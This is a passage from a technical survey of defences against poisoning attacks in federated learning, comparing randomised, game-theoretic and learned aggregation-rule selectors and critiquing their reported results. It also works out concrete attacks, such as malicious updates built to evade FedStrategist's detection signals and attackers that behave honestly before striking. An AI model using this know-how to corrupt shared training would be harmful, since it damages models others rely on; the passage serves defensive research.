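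Simulation sacrifices some privacy, which Xie and colleagues call "a minor trade-off". Some loss of privacy is hard to avoid in any scheme of this kind. To simulate an attack, the server needs some idea of what honest updates look like, and it can't simply copy the updates it receives, because some may be malicious.

Researchers had already worked out how to learn such odds for image classifiers. An attacker can often make a trained classifier misread a picture by changing it so slightly that people don't notice, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. A defender can keep several classifiers and pick one at random for each picture. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an algorithm for setting the odds, which translates directly to aggregation rules:

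1. Start with equal odds.
2. Find the attack that does the most damage on average at the current odds.
3. Measure the damage this attack does under each rule.
4. Lower each rule's probability in proportion to its damage, then adjust the results to the nearest set of odds that add up to one.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In the example with attacks A and B, the server starts by using Krum 50% of the time. Attack A is worse at first, and it does more damage under Krum, so with a step size of 0.005 per point of damage, Krum's probability falls to 42.5% and then to 35%. Attack B is then worse, so Krum's probability rises to about 41%. It keeps moving around the solution of 36%, and smaller steps keep it closer to that value.

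The advantage over linear programming is that the server doesn't have to list every attack in advance. It only needs the best response to its current odds. Meunier and colleagues point out that finding this exactly is usually NP-hard for classifiers, so they allow for an approximate search. Suppose the attack that the server finds does damage within $\delta$ of the true best response's under every rule. With $M$ rules, a maximum possible damage of $D$ and $T$ repetitions, the best odds found lose at most

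$$2\delta + \frac{2D\sqrt{M}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

more than the optimal odds. For two rules and a maximum of 40 points, bringing the second term down to one point takes 12,800 repetitions. This is a worst-case figure, and the repetitions are simulated, so they don't use up rounds of training. But no amount of repetition reduces $2\delta$.

### Attacks missing from the simulation

The $2\delta$ helps us reason about attacks that the server never simulated. Such an attack does little extra harm if some simulated attack does about the same damage under every rule. Similar damage under most rules isn't enough, because the solved odds may favour a rule where the two attacks differ.

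A server that has simulated only A and B predicts a loss of 20.9 points, but would lose 28 if the attacker sent C. That is still slightly less than it would lose with the median alone. The earlier example with 12 clients shows that a server can also do much worse than with a fixed rule. As before, $\varepsilon$ is the scale of the attack, and the table gives the average movement along the honest direction.

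| Server's method | ε = 0.1 | ε = 10 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median only | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Equal odds | 0.2 | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Odds solved for ε = 0.1 and 10 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −3.0 |

Solving the game for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 10 gives Krum a probability of 54%. The model then moves forward by 0.18 under either attack, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 0.1 under equal odds. But an attacker who uses $\varepsilon = 5$ pushes the model three units backwards, more than four times as far as if the server had always used the median. If the server had also simulated $\varepsilon = 5$, it would have used Krum in fewer than 2% of rounds. The strongest attack would still have pushed the model backwards, but only by about 0.8.

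An attacker who knows which attacks the server simulates can solve the same game to find the odds, then look for an attack missing from the simulation. Simulating more attacks makes this harder, but each extra attack can raise but never lower the loss that the server must plan for. Guarding against attacks that no real client could carry out may also lead the server to avoid rules that would have worked well.

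*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) has the same limitation. It assembles a finite table of state-of-the-art attacks and defences for image classifiers and solves the game by linear programming. The solution is exact for the attacks in the table but has no guarantee against new ones. A fair test of RobustTailor or any similar method therefore needs attacks unlike those in its simulation.

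### When random classifiers beat fixed ones

Researchers working on adversarial examples have also studied whether a defender needs randomness. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, analysed a game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty $c$ for each input it alters, representing limited computing power or the risk of detection. They proved that this game has no equilibrium in which both sides use fixed strategies. Once the defender adapts its classifier to the current attack, a different attack becomes the best one.

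They also proved that a mixture can improve on any fixed classifier. The defender takes a classifier $h_1$, finds the best attack on it, and adds a second classifier $h_2$, the best reply to that attack. The defender uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$, which is greater than both $c$ and $1-c$. An attack that fools only $h_2$ now succeeds with probability $1-\alpha$, which is less than the penalty $c$ for attacking, so the attacker has no reason to try it. An attack that fools only $h_1$ succeeds with probability $\alpha$ instead of every time.

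Pinot and colleagues tried a version of this on CIFAR-10. They chose between two classifiers at random, with an 80% chance of using one trained to resist adversarial examples and a 20% chance of using a second one trained on adversarial examples against the first. Under an attack that took account of these odds, the mixture classified 55% of the pictures correctly, compared with 42% for the first classifier alone. On unaltered pictures, the mixture's accuracy was 80%, slightly below the first classifier's 83%. Later attacks, including those in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that existing mixtures were weaker than such tests had suggested.

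Meunier and colleagues removed the penalty and let the attacker choose at random too. They proved that the minimax equality still holds, even though both sides may have infinitely many options. On CIFAR-10, their mixtures beat a single classifier trained to resist attacks by only a little over one percentage point, and took four to twelve times as long to train.

An example with inputs on a line shows the benefit of mixing classifiers. Half of the inputs are labelled negative and lie at 0. The rest are labelled positive and split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier labels everything below −1/2 positive, and the other labels everything above 1/2 positive. The attacker can make either classifier wrong about every input. If the defender picks one of the two at random, the error falls to 3/4, because the attacker can move an input at 0 left to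 fool one classifier or right to fool the other, but not both.

However, a classifier that labels every input negative does better than this mixture. It is wrong only about the positive half, so its error is 1/2 whatever the attacker does. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, show that when there are only two classes and the attacker incurs no penalty for attacking, for any randomised classifier, some fixed classifier does at least as well.

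To see why, let $h(x)$ be the probability that the random classifier labels $x$ positive. Each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 gives a fixed classifier that labels $x$ positive if $h(x) > t$. The error of these fixed classifiers under attack, averaged over all thresholds, equals the random classifier's error, so at least one of them does at least as well. In the example, classifiers with thresholds below 1/2 label both ends of the line positive and have an error of 1. Those with higher thresholds label everything negative and have an error of 1/2, so the average is 3/4.

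This is compatible with the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, in which the attacker incurs a penalty for each altered input. A mixture can deter that attacker by making success too unlikely to justify the penalty, which a fixed classifier can't do. When attacks carry no penalty, mixing still helps a defender who is limited to the two original classifiers, since the better classifier is neither of them. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) has a similar example, in which people alter their own data to get a favourable decision. The best single cut-off has a risk of 0.61, and choosing at random between two cut-offs lowers the risk because nobody can game both.

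With three or more classes, randomness can help even a defender who may use any classifier. Suppose pictures of a cat, a dog and a fox are equally common, and an attacker can alter any two of them into the same image, but not all three. A fixed classifier must give each shared image a single label, so at least one animal in each pair is open to attack. At most one of the three is therefore safe, and the error is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses between the two possible animals by tossing a coin has an error of 1/2. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) identifies three conditions on the structure of the data that are necessary for randomness to help in this way.

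### From classifiers to aggregation rules

The minimax theorem also applies to a server with a finite pool of rules, because the attacker again knows the odds and chooses its attack before the server draws a rule. The theorem requires the damage to be bounded. Lost accuracy is bounded, but distance from the honest average is not if the pool contains a rule such as the plain average, whose output an attacker can shift without limit.

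Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) also proved, in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, that a randomly chosen classifier has no higher risk under attack than the worst one in its set. By the same reasoning, when the aggregation rule is chosen at random, a single attack's average damage can't exceed the damage that the most vulnerable rule would suffer from the attack most harmful to it.

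Instead of picking one classifier, the defender can use a fixed rule that adds up the scores all the classifiers give to each class and chooses the class with the highest total. Dbouk and Shanbhag also constructed a case in which this combined classifier is more vulnerable than any of its members. A majority vote can work better. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a vote among a fixed set of random draws performs nearly as well as the random classifier, and that the number of draws needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks.

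Aggregation rules are easier to combine because they produce vectors, which the server can average. Let $R_j$ be the result of rule $j$ in some round. Instead of drawing one rule with odds $p_j$, the server could run them all and use $\bar R = \sum_j p_j R_j$, which is itself a fixed aggregation rule. For any malicious updates, and with $\bar g$ again standing for the honest average,

$$\langle \bar R, \bar g \rangle = \sum_j p_j \langle R_j, \bar g \rangle, \qquad\quad \lVert \bar R - \bar g \rVert^2 \leq \sum_j p_j \lVert R_j - \bar g \rVert^2$$

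The left-hand equation means that the combined rule moves the model as far in the honest direction as the random draw does on average. The right-hand one means that its squared error is no larger than the draw's average squared error. It can be much smaller. For example, if the honest average is 1 and two rules return 0 and 2, drawing one of them always gives an error of 1, while their average has no error. Both relations hold for every attack, including the best response, so the random draw has no advantage over a fixed weighted average in a single round by either part of the usual definition of robustness.

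Meunier and colleagues proved a similar result for classifiers. A fixed classifier does as well as a random one if the loss and the set of available classifiers are both convex. Classification error isn't convex, so randomness can still help there. Both conditions hold for aggregation with squared distance, because squared distance is convex and the server can output any vector.

Drawing a single rule does save computation, because the server doesn't have to run the whole pool. It may also do better than the weighted average when damage is far from proportional to the error. Suppose a defeated rule returns a vector so large that even a small share of it would ruin the model. The weighted average would ruin the model in the first round of the attack, but a server drawing at random would be safe until it drew that rule.

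Pinot and colleagues' argument about penalties for attacking applies less well to federated learning. Once an attacker controls some clients, it faces no greater penalty for sending a harmful update than for sending an honest one. That changes only if the server can detect malicious clients and exclude them, since an attack that often fails might then not be worth the risk of losing a client.

The largest difference is that a classifier faces each altered picture separately, while a federated model carries the effects of every round into the next. The table of damages also changes during training. The median, for example, becomes easier to reverse as the honest average shrinks, so odds that suit the first thousand rounds may be wrong for the last thousand. A server can solve a new game in every round, but treating each round separately ignores the possibility that an attacker will accept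 little damage now to do more later.

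## Choosing the rule from what the server observes

A server can examine the updates and the model in every round and change its rule when the evidence changes, instead of relying on odds calculated from a table of damages. Ideally, it would use plain averaging while every client is honest and switch to a robust rule during an attack. But malicious clients supply some of the evidence, so they may be able to influence the choice.

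### A bandit that picks the rule

In *FedStrategist*, Haque, Kamal and Hossain (2025) treat the choice of rule as a contextual bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts and sees only the payout of the machine played. In the contextual version, the player also gets some information before each choice. Haque and colleagues credit an earlier system, SARA, with first using a bandit to choose aggregation rules, but SARA bases its choice only on how well each rule has done in the past.

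FedStrategist's pool contains the plain average, the coordinate-wise median and Krum. Each round has five steps:

1. The clients send their updates.
2. The server computes three numbers, which form its state vector: the variance of the updates' lengths, the average cosine similarity between pairs of updates (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular), and the length of the average update.
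3. The server gives each rule a score based on the state vector and applies the rule with the highest score.
4. It tests the new model on a small validation set of its own and calculates a reward.
5. It uses the reward to improve its predictions for the rule it has just used.

The scores come from a standard algorithm called LinUCB. For rule $a$ and state vector $x_t$,

$$\text{score}_a = x_t^{\top}\hat b_a + \alpha\sqrt{x_t^{\top}A_a^{-1}x_t}$$

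The first term is the predicted reward, where $\hat b_a$ holds the coefficients of a linear regression fitted to the rewards observed so far under rule $a$. The matrix $A_a$ summarises the states in which the server has already used the rule. The square root is large when the current state is unlike those, so the server sometimes tries a rule for which it has little relevant data. The constant $\alpha$, which Haque and colleagues set to 1.5, controls how much the server experiments.

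The reward is the gain in accuracy minus a charge for computation:

$$R_t = (\mathrm{Acc}_t - \mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}) - \lambda C_a$$

The researchers assigned rough costs $C_a$ of 0.1 to the plain average, 0.4 to the median and 0.8 to Krum. The operator chooses the weight $\lambda$ given to these costs.

### Results by attack and by λ

Haque and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, five of them malicious. In their standard attack, a malicious client makes its update several times longer. In the stealth attack, it makes its update as long as the average honest one, so the server can no longer detect the attack from the variance of the lengths. The table shows final accuracy with $\lambda = 0.5$.

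| Setting | Plain average | Median | Krum | FedStrategist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very heterogeneous data, standard attack | 20.2% | 27.4% | 10.0% | 28.7% |
| Moderately heterogeneous data, stealth attack | 39.4% | 33.3% | 21.4% | 38.8% |
| Nearly uniform data, standard attack | 43.3% | 44.4% | 40.0% | 44.3% |

FedStrategist came within about 0.6 points of the best fixed rule in every setting, and no fixed rule was as consistent. The median fell six points behind under the stealth attack, and plain averaging fell seven points behind in the first setting. FedStrategist's consistency is useful to an operator who doesn't know which setting to expect. However, Haque and colleagues write that the selector outperforms any single rule, and it does so only in the first setting, by 1.4 points. They report how much accuracy varied over the last ten rounds of training, which doesn't show whether so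 small a lead would hold if the experiment were repeated. They also describe Krum as the best fixed rule in the third setting, but it comes last in their table.

Under the stealth attack, the undefended average did best. Haque and colleagues argue that its model was still compromised and that FedStrategist gave up a little accuracy to protect the model's integrity. But they measured no harm other than lost accuracy, and an untargeted attack aims only to lower accuracy. A simpler explanation is that the attack was weak. FedStrategist also used plain averaging in 94% of rounds at $\lambda = 0.5$, so it rarely applied a defence.

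Their figures don't support their account of $\lambda$ as a control on risk, in which a server with a low $\lambda$ moves towards plain averaging under the stealth attack and one with a high $\lambda$ uses the median and Krum more. The server used plain averaging in 92% of rounds at $\lambda = 0.1$ and in 94% at 0.5, 1 and 2, a difference of only one or two rounds. The formula also works in the opposite direction, because it penalises robust rules more heavily and a higher $\lambda$ makes them less attractive. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the median earns a higher reward than the plain average only if it raises accuracy by at least 0.15 more in that round, which is 15 percentage points if the server records accuracy as a fraction between 0 and 1.

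### Training a policy against simulated attackers

FedStrategist starts untrained and has to learn during the attack. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains the server beforehand. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other picks its best response. Here the server commits first, without knowing which type of attacker it faces. Each round of federated training is one move in the game, and the current model is the state.

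The server's policy is a neural network that takes the current model as input and outputs three numbers. These control both the robust aggregation and a repair that the server applies to the model after training, mainly to remove backdoors. The policy therefore tunes a combined defence instead of choosing among separate rules.

To practise, the server needs simulated clients. Li and colleagues give it a root dataset of 100 images for MNIST or 200 for CIFAR-10 and use generative models to produce as many similar images as the simulation requires. The simulated attackers include published attacks and attackers trained by reinforcement learning. The server looks for policy parameters $\phi$ that solve

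$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[J\big(\phi + \beta\,\hat\nabla J(\tau),\; \psi^*_{\xi},\; \xi\big)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is the type of attack, $\tau$ is the record of one simulated training run, and $J$ is the server's total reward. The term $\beta\,\hat\nabla J(\tau)$ is one step of improvement based on that record, and $\psi^*_\xi$ is the attacker's best response to the improved policy. The server thus looks for a policy that will do well after a small adjustment to the real attacker, even if it isn't the best policy before that adjustment.

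Once real training starts, the server adjusts the policy over 50 of the 500 rounds on MNIST, or 100 of the 1,000 on CIFAR-10. It doesn't have the clients' data, so it estimates its reward from its generated images and from images it reconstructs from the clients' updates. Li and colleagues blur the reconstructed images to protect privacy, but federated learning is supposed to prevent clients' data from being reconstructed.

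The plan of training a defence in advance and adapting it later comes from computer security. In moving target defence, a system keeps changing its configuration so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. Two of the same researchers, Henger Li and Zizhan Zheng, proposed a two-stage version in *Robust Moving Target Defense Against Unknown Attacks* (2022). They used a range of possible attacks to train a policy for changing the configuration, then adapted the policy to the actual attacker using a few observations. The later work applies this plan to federated learning, where the configuration is the defence's settings.

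Li and colleagues compared a simpler version, meta-RL, with several fixed defences on CIFAR-10. Meta-RL is trained only against attackers that don't respond to the defence. Of the 100 clients, 10 made untargeted attacks and 5 or 20 planted backdoors, depending on the attack. Each cell gives the model's accuracy, averaged over 500 rounds, then the backdoor's success rate. NeuroClip is one of the repairs applied after training.

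| Attack | FLTrust | FLTrust with NeuroClip | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% / 11% | 71% / 11% | 71% / 10% |
| Reversed average (*Fall of Empires*) | 68% / 11% | 67% / 10% | 69% / 6% |
| Fang and colleagues' attack | 71% / 10% | 71% / 10% | 71% / 4% |
| Backdoor split among clients | 70% / 80% | 66% / 99% | 67% / 28% |
| Reversed average and simple backdoor | 69% / 100% | 68% / 3% | 69% / 0.3% |
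| Fang and colleagues' attack and split backdoor | 70% / 76% | 60% / 84% | 69% / 21% |

FLTrust did almost as well as the learned policy against the two untargeted attacks, without any training. The policy's advantage is against backdoors, especially those combined with other attacks. FLTrust has no specific protection against backdoors, and the NeuroClip combination, which Li and colleagues tuned by hand, failed against the split backdoor. However, the meta-RL policy was trained against every attack in the table.

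The version that had not practised against attackers trained by reinforcement learning did worse against them. It adapted slowly on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10. The full version, which had practised against such attackers, adapted quickly to them and to Fang and colleagues' attack, which was new to it. Backdoors with an unknown trigger were harder to defend against. When the server had to practise with triggers of its own design and did not reconstruct client data, the real backdoor still succeeded nearly half the time at the end of training.

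Li and colleagues also prove a bound for attacks that the server has never simulated. It limits how far the policy's expected reward against a new attack can be from its average reward against the simulated ones, and it depends on the total variation distance between the training runs that the attacks produce. This distance is 0 if the runs have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Over hundreds of rounds on a model with millions of parameters, two different attacks would normally produce runs that are easy to tell apart, so the distance would be close to 1. The bound is then as wide as the full range of possible rewards and guarantees nothing. RobustTailor's simulated game has the same difficulty with attacks it leaves out.

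### Learning how much to trust each client

A server can also keep using a weighted average and change each client's weight in response to evidence. This gives it a continuous range of aggregation rules and lets it reduce a suspicious client's influence without affecting the others.

Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, gives each client a trust score between 0 and 1, starting at 1, and multiplies the client's usual weight by it. The server checks the direction of each update, its length, and its effect on accuracy on a validation set. It combines these signals into a belief about whether the client is malicious. A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each possible action, then decides whether to raise, lower or keep the client's trust. Between rounds the score changes by

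$$TS_i^{t+1} = TS_i^t\,(1 - \lambda A_i + \eta C_i)$$

where $A_i$ measures how abnormal the client's update looks and $C_i$ how useful it is. In this formula, $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are constants that set how strongly each affects the score.

Palit tested the method on CIFAR-10 against backdoor attacks, with ten clients, 20% of them malicious and half taking part in each round. Averaged over five runs, accuracy reached 61% after 50 rounds, while three other ways of controlling the trust scores, one of them random, stayed near 16%. But the backdoor succeeded 41% of the time, the highest rate of the four. The server could also barely tell malicious clients from honest ones, with a detection ROC-AUC of 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. These results therefore don't show that the deep Q-network achieved its much higher accuracy by identifying the attackers. With very heterogeneous data, accuracy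 fell to 46% and the backdoor's success rate rose to 61%.

Palit proposes the method for systems with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. But all three signals require the server to examine each client's update separately. The experiments imitate secure aggregation by removing some of the signals. Removing them made the backdoor more successful but didn't reduce accuracy.

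Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, make the weights part of the training problem itself. Their method, FedLAW, which the ICLR conference published in 2026, looks for the model $\theta$ and weights $w$ that minimise the weighted loss

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_i(\theta)$$

where $f_i$ is client $i$'s loss. The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed a cap, and only a limited number may be above zero. If the cap is $1/(n-f)$ and at most $n-f$ weights can be positive, the server has to exclude exactly $f$ clients and weight the rest equally.

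Each round requires two exchanges with the clients. The clients first send their gradients $g_i$, and the server uses the current weights to make a trial model. The clients then report their losses $\tilde f_i$ and new gradients $\tilde g_i$ on the trial model. The server scores each client by

$$h_i = w_i + \beta\left(\eta\, g_i^{\top}\sum_j w_j \tilde g_j - \tilde f_i\right)$$

and keeps the clients with the highest scores. A client does well if its gradient agrees with the group's and its reported loss is low. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate for the model and $\beta$ sets how quickly the weights change.

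With 200 clients, 40% of them malicious, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attackers trained on wrong labels. Bulyan, the best of the other methods, reached 62.2%. When the attackers reversed their gradients and the data were more heterogeneous, FedLAW led by 59.4% to 56.2%.

### Attackers who imitate honest clients

Clients report their own losses to FedLAW, so a malicious client can lie about its loss as well as send a harmful gradient. Parsa and colleagues analyse an attacker who reports a slightly low loss to offset a gradient that points the wrong way. They accept that this can work at first and may even raise the attacker's weight, but they argue that a higher weight makes the attacker's disagreement with the group more obvious, so the attacker's score soon falls. A client that reported an implausibly low loss would fail a separate check for outliers.

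They tested this on MNIST with very heterogeneous data. Of the 200 clients, 80 sent reversed gradients with a little noise and reported losses up to one standard deviation below the honest average. The attackers' average weight fell to almost zero by about round 28, only about six rounds later than when they didn't understate their losses. However, reversed gradients are easy to recognise, and the attackers sent them from the start.

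An attacker could instead send gradients close to the honest ones. Parsa and colleagues argue that such an attack is inherently weak, partly because the cap limits each client's weight. But the cap does little to limit a group. With 80 malicious clients out of 200, the cap is 1/120 per client, so if the server selected all 80, they would together hold two thirds of the weight.

The paper's results on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories, also contradict the argument. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* is designed to stay close to the honest updates. The table shows accuracy under this attack with moderately heterogeneous data.

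| Malicious clients | FedLAW | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.9% | 43.1% |
| 20% | 36.9% | 40.9% |
| 30% | 20.3% | 28.3% |
| 40% | 7.5% | 9.0% |

The attack severely reduced accuracy at the higher levels, and FedLAW did worse than an undefended server at every level. When attackers instead reversed their gradients on the same data, FedLAW kept 38% accuracy with 40% malicious clients, while plain averaging fell to 1%. Learned weights protect well against clients whose gradients clearly differ from the rest, but they can be worse than no defence when the attackers' gradients resemble the others.

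### Moving targets without a central server

Decentralised federated learning has no server. Each participant, or node, exchanges models with its neighbours in a network and combines them with its own. *Leveraging MTD to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Decentralized FL with Non-IID Data* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2024) applies moving target defence to this setting by changing which neighbours a node accepts models from and which aggregation rule it uses during training.

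A node judges each neighbour by how similar its model is to the node's and how well it performs on the node's validation data. Similarity alone isn't reliable when data are heterogeneous. In a small demonstration on MNIST, two honest models had a similarity of 0.75 when their data were alike, compared with about 0.5 between honest and malicious models. With heterogeneous data, the two similarities were 0.59 and 0.54. The node groups its neighbours by both measures, drops those that look suspicious and can connect to new ones.

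Feng and colleagues' defence chooses the aggregation rule at random, not from what a node observes. In proactive mode, every honest node draws a new rule each round. In reactive mode, a node draws one only when it detects a malicious neighbour, which it also excludes. They describe a pool of plain averaging, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, but their pseudocode omits plain averaging.

On three image datasets, the complete framework reportedly reduces the damage from several poisoning attacks. Since the framework also filters neighbours and rewires the network, its overall success doesn't measure how much changing the rule contributes.

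Switching may also achieve less than expected from the size of the pool, because a node often has few models to combine. In a ring, one of the tested network shapes, each node starts with two neighbours and combines three models, including its own. The median of three values equals their trimmed mean with one value removed from each end, so switching between those two rules changes nothing. Krum's guarantee doesn't cover even one malicious client among three.

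### How an attacker can steer the choice

LinUCB involves no randomness, so FedStrategist always uses the same rule given the same history and state. An informed attacker can build its own copy of the selector. It can calculate past states from the honest updates, identify past rules by replaying them, and estimate rewards by testing each model on its own data. It can then calculate which rule the server would use in response to any malicious updates it is considering before it sends them, so it can treat the selector as a fixed rule that also depends on earlier rounds. MixTailor keeps this information from the attacker by drawing the rule after the clients have committed their updates.

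The attacker may also be able to keep the attack from showing in the state vector at all. Suppose there are 20 clients, as in FedStrategist's tests, and each honest update is a shared mean of squared length 1 plus independent noise of squared length 50. Five malicious clients each send the sum of −5 times the mean, a random vector of squared length 21 that all five share, and independent noise of squared length 5. Their updates have the same squared length as the honest ones, since 25 + 21 + 5 = 1 + 50.

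Two honest updates have an expected inner product of 1. For an honest and a malicious update it is −5, and for two malicious updates it is 25 + 21 = 46. There are 105, 75 and 10 such pairs, so the average over all 190 pairs is

$$\frac{105 \times 1 + 75 \times (-5) + 10 \times 46}{190} = 1$$

The average would also be 1 if every client were honest. The average cosine similarity is unchanged too, because the updates all have the same length. The length of the average update also stays the same, because it depends only on the lengths and inner products of the individual updates. The server therefore can't detect the attack from these three numbers, even though the plain average moves the model half a unit backwards instead of one unit forwards. Switching to Krum wouldn't help, because the malicious updates lie so close together that Krum would select one of them.

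The server would notice an attack only when its validation accuracy fell, and the attacker can delay the server's response by behaving well first. Suppose that plain averaging has earned an average reward of 0.5 points over 40 quiet rounds, that the server predicts 0.2 for the median, and that each attack then brings a reward of −2. If the state vector always looks the same and we ignore the bonus for unfamiliar rules, the average reward of plain averaging falls below 0.2 after six attacks. After 400 quiet rounds, this takes 55 attacks. The attacker could also attack only when it expects a robust rule, so that plain averaging appears to work better.

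Palit's belief update has a similar weakness because it assumes that a client is either honest or malicious throughout. If each round of good behaviour doubles the odds that a client is honest, 20 rounds raise them to about a million to one. The server would then need 20 rounds of equally strong evidence against the client to bring the odds back to even. It could give less weight to old evidence, but then a client it had caught would recover its reputation sooner.

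FedLAW can become even less responsive. With the cap and limit that exclude exactly $f$ clients, every selected client starts the next round with a weight of $1/(n-f)$ and every excluded client with zero. An excluded client can replace a selected one only if the bracketed part of its score is higher by more than

$$\frac{1}{\beta\,(n-f)}$$

The convergence theorem assumes that $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, so this threshold grows without limit. A client that behaves honestly until the threshold is too high to reach will keep its full weight when it turns malicious. The server could avoid this by keeping $\beta$ constant, but the theorem would no longer apply.

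These papers include little testing against attackers who behave well at first and attack later. Haque and colleagues consider a stealth attacker that hides from one of the three signals, and they leave attacks on several signals at once to future work. Palit's threat model includes only backdoor attacks, with no clients that earn trust first. Parsa and colleagues' analysis starts when honest clients turn malicious, but it assumes that all clients have equal weights at that point, and the attackers in their experiment misbehave from the beginning.

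Li and colleagues come closest. They trained a backdoor attacker by reinforcement learning against the server's policy before federated training began. Such an attacker aims for long-term success, so it could in principle learn to wait. But it trained only against the policy the server had before adapting. Li and colleagues also assume that an attacker's behaviour depends only on the current model, so an attacker can't deliberately change its behaviour once the server has finished adapting. The server's policy is also predictable in use, because TD3, the algorithm that trained it, learns a single action for each state.

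### The cost of a randomised policy

A server could make its choice less predictable by following the selector in most rounds and occasionally drawing a rule at random. Results from FedStrategist's most heterogeneous setting give a rough estimate of how much accuracy this would lose. The median rule reached 27.4% accuracy there, and the three rules averaged 19.2%. If accuracy fell in proportion to the share of random rounds, making 20% of rounds random would lower it by about 1.6 percentage points. An attacker who predicted the selector's choice would still be right in 87% of rounds, because the random draw would give the same rule a third of the time. Drawing at random in every round would reduce this to 33% but lower accuracy by about eight points.

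Randomness would do less harm if the server drew only among rules with similar scores, or made better-scoring rules more likely, as Zhao and colleagues do with a root dataset. But the scores would have to reflect how each rule performs against a well-chosen attack, and FedStrategist's scores reflect only the attacks already used against it.

A predictable selector can include plain averaging fairly safely if it always switches to another rule when updates are very long. A server that picks its rule at random lacks this safeguard, so it would have to shorten long updates first or remove plain averaging from the pool. Removing it would mean losing the rule that did best under the stealth attack and has the least overhead when every client is honest.

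## Attacks aimed at every rule in the pool

A server that picks its aggregation rule at random hides only the next pick from an informed attacker. In MixTailor's adaptive test, the attacker prepared for a single rule and often guessed wrong. An attacker can avoid guessing by looking for updates that work well against the whole pool, or by using updates that would do damage under almost any rule.

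### The best response as a search problem

Let $b$ stand for all the malicious updates in a round, $R_j(b)$ for the vector that rule $j$ then returns, and $p_j$ for the odds of that rule. If damage means movement against the honest average $\bar g$, the best response is

$$b^* = \arg\min_{b} \sum_j p_j \,\langle R_j(b), \bar g \rangle$$

This is an easier goal than the one in MixTailor's appendix, where the attacker has to push the model backwards under every rule. A best response can do no damage under some rules if it does enough under the others.

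The example with 12 clients shows why the search can be hard. Suppose the server chooses between Krum and the median with equal probability, and the two malicious clients send the reversed honest average, scaled by $\varepsilon$. The average step along the honest direction falls from 0.2 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to −2.9 at $\varepsilon = 5$ and −3.9 at $\varepsilon = 7$. At $\varepsilon = 7.1$, Krum selects an honest update instead, and the average step jumps to 0.1.

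The usual optimisation methods fail on such jumps because they follow a slope. As long as Krum selects an honest client, small changes to the malicious updates don't change its output, so there is no slope to follow. With millions of parameters to choose, the attacker may also face many separate peaks. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues write that they know of no polynomial-time algorithm guaranteed to corrupt several rules at once.

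They also point out that checking an attack is easier than designing one. The attacker only has to run each rule on a candidate and average the results, so it can try many candidates and keep the best. In the example, trying the whole numbers from 1 to 10 is enough to find $\varepsilon = 7$. MixTailor's full pool takes about a third of a second to run, which allows nearly 200 candidates a minute. The result may fall short of the best response, but the attacker doesn't need the optimum once the average step is below zero.

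### A Little Is Enough

Some attacks skip the search because they don't depend on the rule. They resemble attack C in the earlier game, which cost 28 points under either rule. The best known is *A Little Is Enough*, which Gilad Baruch, Moran Baruch and Yoav Goldberg published in 2019. Every malicious client sends the honest average, shifted in each coordinate by a small multiple of the honest standard deviation $\sigma$:

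$$g' = \bar g - z\,\sigma$$

As *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) notes, $z$ comes from the number of clients and the normal distribution. The attacker wants enough honest values to lie further out than its own that, together with the malicious ones, they make up a majority. The median then falls on or near the malicious value. The number of honest values needed is $s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - f$, and if honest values follow a normal distribution with cumulative function $\Phi$, the largest suitable $z$ satisfies

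$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n - f - s}{n - f}$$

With ten honest and four malicious clients, a majority is eight, so $s = 4$, $\Phi(z) = 0.6$ and $z$ is about 0.25. *FUSE* (2026) tests a defence with these numbers of clients and uses the same value.

Even a shift this small can reverse the model's direction. If the honest updates among these 14 clients have the same mean and noise as before, the mean in each coordinate is 0.14 standard deviations. If the attacker also chooses the sign of each shift to oppose the honest average, the malicious value is 0.14 − 0.25 = −0.11 standard deviations. The original attack instead subtracts from every coordinate, which pushes the model off course but not necessarily backwards.

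| Rule | Movement along the honest direction |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5 |
| Krum | −0.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | −0.3 |

Krum selects a malicious update because that update lies nearer the centre than any honest one. The attack also pulls the median most of the way to the malicious value. No choice of selection probabilities can make a pool of these two rules resist the attack, whereas plain averaging, with no defence, still moves the model in the right direction at half the normal speed.

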